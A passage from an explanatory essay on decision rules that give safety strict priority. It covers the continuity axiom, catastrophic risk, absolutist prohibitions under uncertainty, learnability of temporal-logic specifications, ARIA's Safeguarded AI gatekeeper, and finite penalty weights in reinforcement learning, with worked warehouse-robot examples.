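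William MacAskill and Guive Assadi dispute this condition in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They argue that futures that avoid catastrophe may differ enormously in value, and that people today may be able to influence which one comes about, for example through institutions that become permanent. If a catastrophe is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1, the expected value of the future is the probability p of avoiding catastrophe times the average value of a future that avoids it. Suppose p is 0.8 and the average is 0.1. Raising p to 0.81 adds 0.001, while raising the average to 0.12 adds 0.016. Maxipok recommends the first even though the second adds sixteen times as much.

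The objection depends on whether anyone can make such a lasting improvement. If efforts to improve institutions fade within a few centuries while extinction is permanent, maxipok may still be good advice. Neither side has to reject continuity, because the dispute is about how much okay futures differ in value and whether people can influence them.

### When free information hurts

Someone who maximises expected utility never loses on average by receiving free information, because they can always ignore it. This doesn't hold for rules with a cap between zero and one.

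Suppose the cap on the probability of failure is 5%. A risky option is worth 10 on average, counting failures, and a safe option never fails and is worth 2. The risky option never fails in the good state of the world, which has probability 0.9, and fails with probability 0.4 in the bad state. Its probability of failure is 0.1 · 0.4 = 4%, which meets the cap, so someone who follows Telser's rule chooses it.

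Now suppose that they learn the state before choosing, and the cap applies to what they then know. In the good state they still choose the risky option. In the bad state its probability of failure is 40%, so they have to choose the safe one. The expected value is

0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 2 = 9.2.

They would therefore pay up to 0.8 to avoid learning the state. Learning it would reduce the probability of failure from 4% to zero, but reducing a risk that is already below the cap has no value under Telser's rule.

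A small change in the risk can make harmful information valuable. If the risky option failed with probability 0.51 in the bad state, its overall probability of failure would be 5.1%. Without information, only the safe option, worth 2, would meet the cap. With information, the expected value would again be 9.2, so learning the state would be worth 7.2.

Blau drew attention to this problem in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), and it became known as Blau's dilemma. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming in the 1950s, replied in 1975, and the debate continued into the 1980s.

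One way to defend the cap is to apply it once, to the whole plan, before any information arrives. The plan "choose the risky option in both states" then remains allowed after the state is revealed, because its overall probability of failure is still 4%. Information can't make the best plan worse, since any plan that ignores it is still available.

But this defence requires someone who learns that the state is bad to carry on with an option that has a 40% chance of failure, even though they would have rejected that option if they had first met the choice in that state. In Haviv's example, too, one branch of the plan used an allowance that another branch had left unused. Someone who follows a cap between zero and one must therefore either avoid information or carry out plans that the cap would forbid if it applied at the time.

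### Why the problem disappears at a cap of zero

As shown earlier, a policy with p = 1 still has p = 1 after every event of positive probability. With a cap of zero, a plan therefore meets the requirement before the state is revealed if and only if it meets it afterwards, so someone who receives information can always ignore it.

In the example, the risky option no longer meets the cap when the state is unknown, so the decision-maker chooses the safe option, worth 2. Someone who learns the state can choose the risky option in the good state and the safe one in the bad state, for an expected value of 9.2. The information is therefore worth 7.2 and adds no risk.

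Under the lexicographic rule, choosing the best option in each state can't produce a worse overall result than making the same choice in all of them, even if no option has p = 1. This is because both p and the secondary expected utility are averages over states.

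## Is it irrational to refuse every risk of catastrophe?

The lexicographic rule violates only the continuity axiom, so whether it is defensible depends on whether a rational person must satisfy continuity. The standard objection to the axiom is a bet on one's life. *The topology of fear* (Chichilnisky, 2009) discusses the economist Kenneth Arrow's version, a choice between receiving nothing and receiving one cent with a small probability of death. Arrow's own continuity axiom, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, implies that one should take the cent if the probability of death is small enough. Arrow admitted that this might at first sound outrageous.

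The usual reply is that people take such bets all the time. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of someone who goes back across a street for a dropped £5 note, although a car might kill them on the way. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, add the driver who doesn't bother with a seat belt. They answer that such behaviour doesn't settle whether refusing the risk is irrational. If rationality requires continuity, someone who refuses must be unreasonable, and the fact that others accept the risk can't show that. At most, such behaviour counts against a person who claims to put survival before everything else and still goes back for the £5.

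### Small steps from comfort to ruin

The philosopher Larry Temkin argued in 2001 that rejecting continuity for catastrophes creates other problems. His example is a list of yearly incomes that starts above a million dollars and falls by one dollar at a time to zero. Continuity is plausible for three neighbouring incomes, because a large enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for a small risk of losing one. Continuity is much less plausible when the possible loss is huge. Someone with a million dollars a year may think no chance of one more dollar is worth any risk of having no income.

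Temkin claimed that the easy cases imply the extreme one, given transitivity and a principle called substitution of equivalents. Under this principle, which follows from independence, replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good prize leaves the lottery equally good. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that his proof was circular and supplied a better one. His proof assigned every lottery a real-valued expected utility, which already guarantees continuity.

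Take five outcomes, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e, where e is a disaster, and suppose that continuity holds for neighbours with these weights:

b ∼ 0.9a + 0.1c, c ∼ 0.9b + 0.1d, d ∼ 0.9c + 0.1e.

Substituting the third mixture for d in the second, and the result for c in the first, gives

b ∼ 0.9a + 0.09b + 0.009c + 0.001e.

So b is exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.1% chance of disaster and a best prize, a, that is only slightly better than b. With the same weights and a list of incomes from $1,000,001 down to zero, the chance of having no income would be 1 in 10^1,000,000, which is still positive.

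Stefánsson credits Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, and Jensen (2012) in *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom*, with showing that this and full independence together imply continuity. Hausner's utility vectors show why. Equally good lotteries have the same vector, so if b is as good as a mixture of a and c, b's vector lies between the vectors of a and c on the straight line through them. The same reasoning applied to b, c and d puts d's vector on that line, and so on down the list. Outcomes whose vectors all lie on one line can each be represented by a single number, so continuity holds for all of them.

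Anyone who still refuses the risk of ruin has to reject one of the premises. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz regard giving up transitivity as a desperate measure. Substitution is easier to doubt. Someone who values safety might find a sure $1,000 exactly as good as a 0.9 chance of $3,000, yet prefer a 0.45 chance of $3,000 to a 0.5 chance of $1,000. But a similar conclusion follows without substitution if continuity in easy cases covers lotteries as well as outcomes. The lexicographic rule satisfies both transitivity and substitution, so its defenders can't answer the argument by rejecting either.

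Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the remaining premise, continuity in easy cases. Somewhere on Temkin's list, incomes stop being satisfactory. A person who is sure of a satisfactory income could reasonably refuse to risk an unsatisfactory one to gain a dollar, even though the possible loss is also only a dollar. Because nobody can say exactly where incomes stop being satisfactory, no single application of the premise looks false. The same is true of the claim that removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, which also leads to an absurd conclusion when applied repeatedly.

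Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also consider scoring each outcome 1 for life or 0 for death and comparing lotteries by expected score before anything else. A specification divides runs in the same two-way fashion. No series of slight worsenings then leads from life to death. But a lottery's expected score is its chance of survival, which can be any number between 0 and 1, so a lottery with a very slightly lower chance is worse whatever else it offers. They find this counterintuitive. They therefore defend refusing to risk a catastrophe for a small improvement, but not the lexicographic rule, which also forbids taking the risk for a large one.

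### The trade-off that strict priority denies

Stefánsson reaches a similar result without independence, which he thinks there is separate reason to reject. His argument is about people who, when nothing is uncertain, want as much as possible of some continuous quantity, such as lifetime income. This aim alone doesn't commit them to continuity under risk. He ranks a finite list of outcomes from O₁, a catastrophe, to Oₙ, which is very good, and adds three premises:

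1. Continuity for neighbours. Each outcome between the best and the worst is exactly as good as some mixture of the outcomes just above and just below it.
2. Downward trade-off. Take a lottery between a good outcome and a worse one. If the worse outcome moves one step further down the list, some change in the probabilities, short of making the good outcome certain, exactly makes up for it.
3. Transitivity of indifference. If L ∼ M and M ∼ N, then L ∼ N.

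Suppose there are five outcomes, worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to someone who values lotteries at their average. By the first premise, O₄ is exactly as good as an even chance of O₅ or O₃. The second premise then replaces O₃ with O₂, which requires reducing the chance of the worse outcome from 1/2 to 1/3. A further step replaces O₂ with O₁ and reduces the chance to 1/4. By transitivity,

O₄ ∼ ¾O₅ + ¼O₁.

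Other people would need other probabilities, but the argument requires only that some probability strictly between 0 and 1 works at each step. A person who accepts the premises would therefore give up the second-best outcome for some gamble between the best and the worst. A fourth premise, which allows similar trade-offs when the good outcome moves up the list, extends the result to full continuity.

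Limiting the first premise to non-catastrophic outcomes doesn't stop the argument, because the second premise still leads from the last acceptable outcome to the first catastrophic one. A defender of strict priority must therefore deny the downward trade-off at that step. The lexicographic rule denies it because, once a violating outcome replaces the worse one, no change in the probabilities that stops short of certainty brings p back to 1. The rule also violates continuity for neighbouring outcomes at that step.

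This denial is easier to defend if falling below the line brings some loss besides the lower income. Suppose that an income below $20,000 a year counts as a catastrophe. One lottery gives a 99.9% chance of a million dollars a year and otherwise $20,000. Another gives a 99.9999% chance of a million and otherwise $19,999. Strict priority favours the first, although its bad outcome is a thousand times as likely and only a dollar better. Someone who cares only about the amount of income can hardly defend that choice. But for a farming family, falling below the line might mean losing the farm. If they object to that loss in itself, they aren't maximising a continuous quantity, and Stefánsson's argument doesn't apply to them.

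Stefánsson also cites Bostrom's maxipok as a rule that violates continuity, but maxipok does so only if a secondary preference breaks ties among the futures that avoid catastrophe.

### A cent and a billion dollars

Many people hold a less extreme view: no risk of death is worth taking for a cent, but a tiny one is worth taking for a billion dollars. Stefánsson proposes an axiom of this kind, distance continuity. In his example there are ten outcomes, only the worst is catastrophic, and a gain is large enough if it covers at least seven steps. O₃ is then exactly as good as some gamble between O₁₀ and O₁, but O₉ isn't, because the gain from O₉ to O₁₀ is too small. The axiom is consistent with continuity among the other nine outcomes and with a trade-off premise that doesn't extend to catastrophe. The lexicographic rule forbids taking any chance of catastrophe, even for an arbitrarily large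 improvement. Stefánsson acknowledges that some people may hold this view, but he finds it too extreme.

However, the compromise is incompatible with independence if continuity holds among safe outcomes. Suppose that someone would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for a billion dollars. By continuity, some chance of a billion dollars is exactly as good to them as a cent; say it is 1 in 10¹¹. By independence, they would also prefer a 1 in 10¹¹ chance of the deal, including its risk, to nothing. This gamble carries a 1 in 10¹⁷ risk of death, and its chance of paying a billion is slightly less than 1 in 10¹¹. A cent with the same risk of death is therefore better than the gamble, and so better than nothing, which means they must accept that risk for a cent.

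If independence holds, either every gain justifies some risk of the catastrophe or no gain does. This is a strong argument for continuity, because few people would turn down a cure for every non-fatal disease to avoid a 1 in 10¹⁷ risk of disaster. Someone who did would still be consistent, however. Stefánsson can keep the compromise because he doesn't accept independence.

### A fixed weight for rare disasters

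Chichilnisky argues that expected utility theory gives too little weight to rare catastrophes. In her model, each state of the world is a real number, such as the size of the year's largest earthquake. A lottery f assigns each state x a utility f(x) within fixed bounds. She proposes three axioms: the ranking of lotteries must be (1) linear and continuous, (2) sensitive to rare events, and (3) sensitive to frequent events. For continuity, two lotteries are close only if their utilities are close in virtually every state.

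A ranking is insensitive to rare events, in her sense, if for any two lotteries there is some ε > 0 such that no change confined to events with probability below ε affects which of them is better. Expected utility is insensitive in this sense, but because ε depends on the two lotteries, an expected-utility maximiser can still give great weight to a one-in-a-billion disaster if the disaster is bad enough.

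Rankings that satisfy all three axioms have the form

W(f) = λE(f) + (1 − λ)R(f), with 0 < λ < 1.

E(f) is an expected utility, and R(f) depends only on rare events. In a simple case, R(f) is the value that f(x) approaches as x grows without limit. Suppose λ is 0.9, doing nothing has a value of 0, and a project yields 1 unless the earthquake exceeds size t, when it yields −1,000. As t rises, the disaster becomes less likely and E approaches 1, but R stays at −1,000. W therefore approaches 0.9 − 100 = −99.1, and the project is not worthwhile however unlikely the disaster is. If the project yielded 200 instead of 1, W would approach 180 − 100 = 80, and the project would be worthwhile for a large enough t. R gives the disaster a fixed, finite weight even as its probability shrinks, but a large enough gain can outweigh it.

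Chichilnisky drops Arrow's axiom of monotone continuity. The axiom concerns sequences of events that shrink until no state belongs to all of them, such as earthquakes above size 1, size 2, size 3 and so on. If one action is better than another, the axiom requires it to stay better when some fixed consequence, even death, replaces the result of either action in an event far enough along the sequence. Chichilnisky proves that this axiom is equivalent to insensitivity to rare events.

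Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom concerns mixtures of three fixed lotteries. Chichilnisky's rankings satisfy it if mixing two lotteries averages their utilities in each state. The value W of a mixture is then a single real number, the average of the two lotteries' values, so some mixture of the best and worst lotteries always has the same value as the middle one. Her rankings also satisfy Herstein and Milnor's closed-set axiom for these mixtures, although she describes that axiom as a relative of Arrow's.

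The two conditions differ when the same death can have different causes. Suppose that a roulette wheel, rather than an earthquake, causes the loss of 1,000, with a probability of one in a billion in every state. Both E and R are then just below 1, so the project that yields 1 is worthwhile. The ranking accepts a one-in-a-billion risk of death from the wheel but rejects an equal risk from an extreme earthquake. The lexicographic rule rejects both risks, and it violates both Arrow's axiom and von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Chichilnisky's axioms therefore cannot be used to defend strict priority.

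### Sure losses and forgone gains

Philosophers often defend the axioms by showing that people who break them lose money. A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew all the offers in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he finds only what he calls almost a money-pump argument.

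For example, suppose a warehouse manager has a mixture of Fast and a one-in-a-trillion chance of Crash. Someone offers to replace it with Fast for certain, in exchange for one parcel an hour. Under the lexicographic rule, the manager accepts, and would still accept if the chance of Crash were a million times smaller. The manager will almost certainly have given up the parcels for nothing. But the loss isn't sure, because the trade had a small chance of preventing a crash.

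To count this as irrational, Gustafsson needs a further principle that forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses, and that infinite differences in preference might justify such payments. Strict priority is an infinite difference in preference, so the argument has little force against anyone prepared to defend it.

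Someone who follows the lexicographic rule and plans ahead through a finite series of offers cannot suffer a sure loss. As in the case of free information, choosing the best option at each stage produces the best plan overall. One available plan is to decline every offer. A plan that always led to the same result as declining, minus a fee, would have the same p and a lower secondary utility, so it would rank below declining. Gustafsson cites a similar result for another ranking that violates only continuity. That ranking compares two lotteries by the worst outcome whose probability differs between them.

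Following the rule can mean giving up large gains. Suppose someone receives a million offers, each of one dollar with a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. Accepting them all would bring a million dollars at a total risk of about one in a million. A person who refuses each offer gets nothing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this a challenging objection and reply that refusing one such offer may be reasonable even if refusing all of them as a policy isn't.

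That reply doesn't help someone who accepts independence and transitivity. If they would refuse each offer however much they had already won, each further offer makes the package worse, so the whole package is worse than accepting no offers. A follower of the lexicographic rule accepts this conclusion. By their own ranking, nothing they gave up could have justified the risk. An objector can't show that their choices conflict with one another, and has to argue instead that a million dollars is worth a one-in-a-million risk of death.

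### Which runs count as catastrophes

All these arguments assume an outcome that is plainly terrible. But a probability-one requirement gives strict priority to satisfying its specification, even if the specification forbids something much milder. Suppose φ is "never touch a person at more than 0.25 metres per second". One robot bumps into someone at exactly 0.25 metres per second every hour, so it satisfies φ with p = 1. Another has a one-in-a-billion chance of bumping into someone once at 0.26 metres per second, and otherwise never touches anyone. The lexicographic rule ranks the first robot higher. If harm increases smoothly with speed, Stefánsson's trade-off premise is hard to deny here, and strict priority for this φ is hard to defend. If φ were "never kill anyone", a defender could at least claim that violating it is a different kind of harm.

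A requirement is also a policy. If ten thousand robots run the same software, the requirement governs every decision they make. Its designer therefore has to justify everything the robots give up in total, and can't defend the requirement as a one-time refusal.

Someone whose own preferences satisfy continuity may still have good reason to impose such a requirement. Suppose a designer doubts the robots' estimates of small risks. She expects a strict requirement to reduce utility by 5 units through lost work, but to prevent mistakes that would reduce it by 8. Imposing the requirement then maximises her expected utility, even though the robots' ranking violates continuity. If she expected the lost work to reduce utility by 9 units instead, she would drop the requirement, whereas someone who gave φ strict priority would keep it.

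## What can such a ranking recommend when no option is free of risk?

A probability-one requirement is useful only if some policy can meet it, and in a realistic world model there may be no such policy. Bearings seize, sensors fail, and cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in computer memory. If the model gives these failures a positive probability, and any of them could make a warehouse robot hit someone, every policy has p below 1. The pass-or-fail rule then rejects every policy, and the constrained rule leaves none to choose from.

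The lexicographic rule still ranks the policies, but almost always in the same order as the probability rule, because secondary utility counts only when two policies have exactly the same p. In the earlier brake-failure example, Fast and Slow tied because the chance of brake failure was the same for both. But if Fast's harder braking wore out the brakes even slightly sooner, Slow would rank first. Taking a different aisle or turning a moment later also changes the risk a little, so exact ties are rare.

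Suppose a policy called Steady has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone in a year and moves 500 parcels an hour. Another, Timid, lowers that risk by one in a trillion but moves only 10 parcels an hour. The lexicographic rule selects Timid. Over a trillion robot-years, Timid would hit about 999,999 people instead of a million and move about 4 × 10¹⁸ fewer parcels.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

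Moral philosophers have raised the same problem for absolutist theories, which forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask what such a theory should recommend when nobody knows whether an act is of the forbidden kind. Their example is killing a skier who, perhaps unintentionally, endangers several other people. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the objection to every theory that gives one consideration strict priority over another. He considers three ways such a theory could deal with risk and finds fault with each.

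The theory could reject every risk of a violation, as the lexicographic rule does. Huemer thinks this is far too demanding. Suppose producing artistic masterpieces has strict priority over helping people whose lives are barely worth living. Paying almost anyone to paint has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so all charitable money would have to go to art. An absolute ban on breaking promises is even more restrictive. Any act might break a forgotten promise, so every act would be wrong, just as every policy fails under the pass-or-fail rule.

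At the other extreme, the priority could apply only when a violation is certain. Then it would almost never apply, and enough parcels could justify a 99.99% chance of a collision.

The remaining option is to permit risks up to a threshold. Suppose a court may convict if the chance that the defendant is innocent is at most 5%. Two convictions, each with an independent 4% chance of error, are then individually acceptable. But the chance that at least one defendant is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the two convictions together exceed the threshold. Huemer objects that if each of two acts is right whether or not one performs the other, performing both should be right too.

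### Judging acts together, or person by person

A defender of thresholds can reply that the limit applies to the whole sequence of acts, so the first conviction makes the second one wrong. Huemer answers with a policy of convicting only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, which is 0.005% if the threshold is 5%. If every conviction carried a risk close to 0.005%, the total risk would pass 5% after about a thousand convictions, and a large country would have to stop punishing anyone.

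It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If other people's acts count, each jury's standard of proof depends on what all earlier juries did. If only a person's own acts count, two members of the same jury may need different standards because one has served before.

Another reply is to limit the risk to each person instead of the total risk. A criminal justice system is almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, but it may impose only a small risk on any particular innocent person. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random. Each city has a million innocent inhabitants. A limit of 10% per person forbids shooting the man but allows destroying the city.

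Some absolutists avoid the problem by forbidding only intentional harm, since people may be certain of their own intentions. Huemer replies that someone can intentionally harm a person without knowing whether that person is innocent, so absolutists must still decide how much risk to accept. Engineers can similarly write φ about the controller's commands instead of their physical effects. "Never command a speed above 0.25 metres per second" can have p = 1 in a model where the motor sometimes malfunctions, but the proof doesn't cover what happens during a malfunction.

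### Ignoring small chances and small differences

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can guide action under risk if people ignore small enough chances of violating a duty. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) also argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. Ignoring every chance below one in a million would make Steady acceptable if its risk were slightly lower. However, this rule brings back a threshold, and a million ignored chances can together make disaster probable.

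One could also ignore small differences in risk, but this can break transitivity, as the slack rule described earlier showed. Even without a secondary goal, indifference becomes intransitive. Someone who ignores differences below one in a billion is indifferent between risks of 1 and 1.6 in a billion, and between 1.6 and 2.2, but not between 1 and 2.2.

If a designer ignores a one-in-a-billion difference in risk and compares each new version of a program only with the one before, every update that brings a small benefit and adds 0.6 in a billion to the risk looks worthwhile. After ten thousand such updates, the risk has risen by six in a million, which is six thousand times the difference the designer meant to ignore.

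Sorting risks into fixed classes, such as 0 to 1 in a billion and 1 to 2 in a billion, restores transitivity. But it violates independence if secondary utility decides within each class. A policy with a risk of 0.6 in a billion that moves 500 parcels an hour then ranks above one with a risk of 0.2 in a billion that moves 10. Mixing each policy half and half with a third whose risk is 1.6 in a billion gives risks of 1.1 and 0.9 in a billion. These fall in different classes, so the preference reverses. A difference of one in a trillion can still decide the ranking when the two risks lie on opposite sides of a class boundary.

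### Risks that accumulate

A system with an independent one-in-a-million risk per step has about a 37% chance of getting through a million steps safely, as in the earlier example of an hourly risk. Someone who accepts any step with a risk of at most one in a million may therefore accept a 63% chance of disaster over the whole run. Keeping the total risk over a million steps below 0.1% requires a risk of about one in a billion per step.

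Over an unlimited horizon, any constant risk brings p down to zero. A robot with a one-in-a-million risk per hour and one with a one-in-ten risk per hour therefore both have p = 0, so the lexicographic rule ranks them by parcels moved and ignores the difference in safety.

If the robots can shut down safely, the rule instead recommends never starting them. A robot that works for N hours and then stops has a positive p, so it ranks above every robot that runs forever at a constant risk, and stopping earlier raises p further. A fixed horizon, such as ten years of service, prevents the tie at zero, but the designer has to choose the horizon, and the rule still favours the slightest reduction in risk within it.

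### What a clean test record can establish

A ranking that depends on tiny differences in risk also needs very precise estimates. Suppose that a robot completes n independent test runs without a failure. If its true probability of failure per run is q, the chance of such a record is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on q:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand runs without a failure give a bound of about 0.3%, and a million give about three in a million, but no finite number of runs gives a bound of zero.

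Telling Steady from Timid would be far harder, because their risks are both about one in a million and differ by one in a trillion. For that difference to be twice the standard error of the comparison, each policy would need about 8 × 10¹⁸ year-long test runs. In practice, the lexicographic rule's choice of which policy to rank first would depend on the model's assumptions rather than on test results.

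The 3/n bound also requires test conditions to match those in actual use. Dalrymple (2024) makes this point about safety tests of AI models in *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). These tests use a finite set of prompts, and users may try prompting strategies outside it. A test can prove that a problem exists, but passing it gives very little confidence that there isn't one.

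### Why unlimited horizons are hard to learn

A learning algorithm faces the same difficulty when it has to estimate unknown transition probabilities from samples. The usual standard, PAC ("probably approximately correct"), requires the algorithm to produce, with high probability, a policy close to the best one after a limited number of samples. The number of samples may depend on the size of the model and on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

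*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm meets this standard for all "never" specifications. The models in the proof are like two rooms. A robot starts in one and may move permanently to the other. One room is perfectly safe and the other carries a tiny risk of disaster at every step, but the robot doesn't know which is which.

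If the risk is one in a billion per step, there is about a 99.9% chance that a million sampled steps in each room will show no disaster. The samples then give no reason to prefer either room, yet staying forever in the safe room gives p = 1 and staying forever in the other gives p = 0. More samples would help detect a risk of this size, but any fixed number of samples could miss a smaller one.

Over a thousand steps, by contrast, the wrong room gives a p of about 0.999999, so choosing it does almost no harm. The length of the horizon is decisive. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a specification in linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of initial steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. "Stay upright for 100 steps" qualifies, but "always stay upright" and "eventually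 reach the goal" don't.

Their proof also uses a pair of models that are hard to tell apart. One action leads to the goal and the other to a trap, each with probability r per attempt, and otherwise nothing happens. An algorithm that has seen neither transition can only guess which action is which. To find a near-optimal policy with probability at least 0.9 in both models, it needs at least

log 0.2 / log(1 − r)

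samples. This is about 1,600 when r is 0.001 and 1.6 million when r is one in a million. Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms with values of r from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as r fell.

### Guarantees with extra assumptions, or only in the limit

PAC guarantees become possible if the algorithm knows the smallest positive transition probability in the model. Suppose every possible transition is known to have a probability of at least 0.01. If one hasn't occurred in a thousand attempts, it is almost certainly impossible, because the probability of a possible one not occurring in that many attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Alur and colleagues report another guarantee for algorithms that know which transitions are possible. Samples alone cannot provide either kind of information. For a physical system, somebody still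 has to justify the claim that no failure has a probability between zero and 0.01.

Newer work aims for convergence to the best policy in the limit, which is a weaker guarantee than PAC. Alur and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm could achieve this without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) does so by translating a specification into a long-run average reward, so that any policy that maximises the reward also maximises p. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives a more direct algorithm for "eventually reach the goal", which improves its estimates in stages, and notes that any such algorithm can also serve for other LTL specifications. Convergence in the limit doesn't bound how long it will take to learn a good enough policy, so a designer can't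 use it to decide when to deploy the system.

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) instead uses regret, the amount an algorithm loses while learning, compared with the best policy. Its definition of regret comes from work on communicating MDPs, in which some policy can get from any state to any other. Such MDPs can't model an irreversible catastrophe. Yang and colleagues' set-up likewise lets the learner return to the starting state at any time, which is easy in a simulator but impossible after a real disaster.

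### Proving a bound instead of p = 1

A proof that p = 1 avoids the limits of sampling, but it applies only to the model. Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA asks for a different kind of proof, using a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system against a mathematical model of its surroundings and allow it to operate only within agreed limits, such as an upper bound on the probability that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The thesis also calls for guarantees over finite horizons, which avoid the certain failure that a constant risk produces in the long run.

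A bound on the risk of failure is less sensitive than p = 1 to small changes in the model. If a modeller adds a failure with a probability of one in a billion, a bound of one in a million rises by at most 0.1%, whereas a proof of p = 1 may no longer hold. A bound can also include doubts about the model. If the risk within the model is at most one in a million, and the chance that the model omits something important is at most one in a thousand, the overall risk is at most 0.001001. Proving p = 1 within the model would lower that bound only to 0.001, so checking the model would be a better use of effort than perfecting the proof.

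Dalrymple therefore wants human teams to audit the models, and monitoring during operation to detect when the real environment differs from them. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), keeps the bound on harm as an example of a specification. But according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the programme has moved away from building specialised AI systems and now concentrates on verification tools and cybersecurity.

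The comparison with doing nothing matters if the bound becomes a strict requirement. A robot that stays switched off never causes harm that it would have avoided by doing nothing, so at least one policy always satisfies this φ with p = 1. If every useful policy adds some risk, the robot stays off under both the constrained rule and the lexicographic rule, whereas a positive bound allows it to work.

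But a positive bound is also a threshold, so Huemer's objection applies. Ten thousand robots, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, together have an almost 1% chance of causing harm. A bound of one in a million for each robot is therefore much weaker than the same bound for the whole fleet.

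## Can a large finite penalty replace a strict priority?

Engineers who want safety to come first seldom use a lexicographic rule. They usually attach a large penalty to violations and maximise a single number,

v + wp,

where v is again the secondary expected utility and w is a large positive weight. A bonus of w for satisfying φ has the same effect as a penalty of w for violating it, since the two scores differ only by the constant w. The sum is the expected value of one utility function, which adds w to the secondary utility of every run that satisfies φ. It therefore obeys all four axioms, including continuity.

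Among policies A to D from the first section, B scores highest if the weight w is above 480,000, so the weighted score then selects the same policy as the lexicographic rule. B (p = 1, 20 parcels an hour) scores w + 20 and C (p = 0.999, 500 parcels) scores 0.999w + 500, so B beats C if w is above 480,000. B beats D (p = 0.5, 900 parcels) if w is above 1,760, and it beats A (p = 1, 10 parcels) under any weight.

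### Why a finite weight is enough in a fixed finite model

The same reasoning works for any finite list of policies in a known model. Let p* be the highest p on the list, Δ the gap between p* and the next-highest value, and R the difference between the highest and lowest v. Let L be a lexicographic optimum, which has p = p* and the highest v among the policies that do. If a policy M has a lower p, it falls short by at least Δ, so L's score exceeds M's by at least

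wΔ − R,

which is positive when w > R/Δ. If M also has p = p*, the terms in w cancel and v decides. Every w above R/Δ therefore selects a lexicographic optimum. If all the policies have the same p, any w will do.

For the four policies, Δ is 0.001 and R is 890, so a weight above 890,000 is sufficient, although 480,000 is the true threshold.

A finite MDP with a fixed horizon has finitely many deterministic policies, so the non-zero differences in p between them have a smallest value. Randomising can't improve on the best of these policies, because a randomised policy's score is an average of theirs. Without a fixed horizon, the number of deterministic policies can be infinite. The robot that always earned more by delaying its delivery one more step has no best policy under any positive w, just as it had none under the lexicographic rule.

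A designer can find a lower bound for Δ without listing every policy. If every transition probability is a multiple of 1/k and a run lasts T steps, each run's probability is a multiple of 1/kᵀ, and so is every deterministic policy's p. Then Δ is at least 1/kᵀ, and any w above R·kᵀ is sufficient. With k = 100, T = 10 and R = 1,000, this threshold is 10²³. Δ is usually much larger than this bound, but a designer who used such a large w to be safe would run into rounding errors. Standard double-precision numbers hold about 16 significant digits, so adding a secondary utility of 1,000 to 10²³ still gives 10²³, and v could no longer break ties.

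A sufficient weight reproduces the lexicographic choice but not the whole lexicographic ranking. With w in place of the infinite penalty I, the earlier mixture of Fast and Crash is as good as Slow when the chance of Crash is 10/(w + 20). At w = 1,000,000, the mixture beats Slow if that chance is below about one in 100,000, whereas the lexicographic rule prefers Slow at any nonzero chance. This disagreement doesn't affect the choice while Fast is available, because Fast beats them both.

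### How large the penalty must be when rewards are discounted

Reinforcement learning researchers have derived similar thresholds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers a system whose actions have no random effects, and which receives −C at every step after it fails. If an unsafe action always leads to failure within H steps, safe actions have higher values than unsafe ones whenever

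C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where rewards lie between r_min and r_max and γ is the discount factor. No small differences in p arise here, because each action either leads to failure or doesn't. The penalty has to be large only because discounting shrinks a distant failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.1 if failure is at most 10 steps away and about 23,000 if it may be 1,000 steps away.

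*Safe Value Functions* (2021) also finds a finite threshold, and warns that it can be extremely large if the system discounts heavily compared with the time to failure. In *ROSARL* (2023), the penalty needed also depends on the size of the model. Calculating any of the three thresholds requires knowledge of the environment.

### A weight chosen before the environment is known

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, consider a system that can give up on its goal by incurring a penalty D. They prove that in any given problem, the system will choose the policy with the higher probability of success if D is large enough. A sufficient value is that policy's expected cost divided by the difference in probability, which has the same form as R/Δ. But they also prove that for any D fixed in advance, there is a problem in which the system will choose the less reliable policy.

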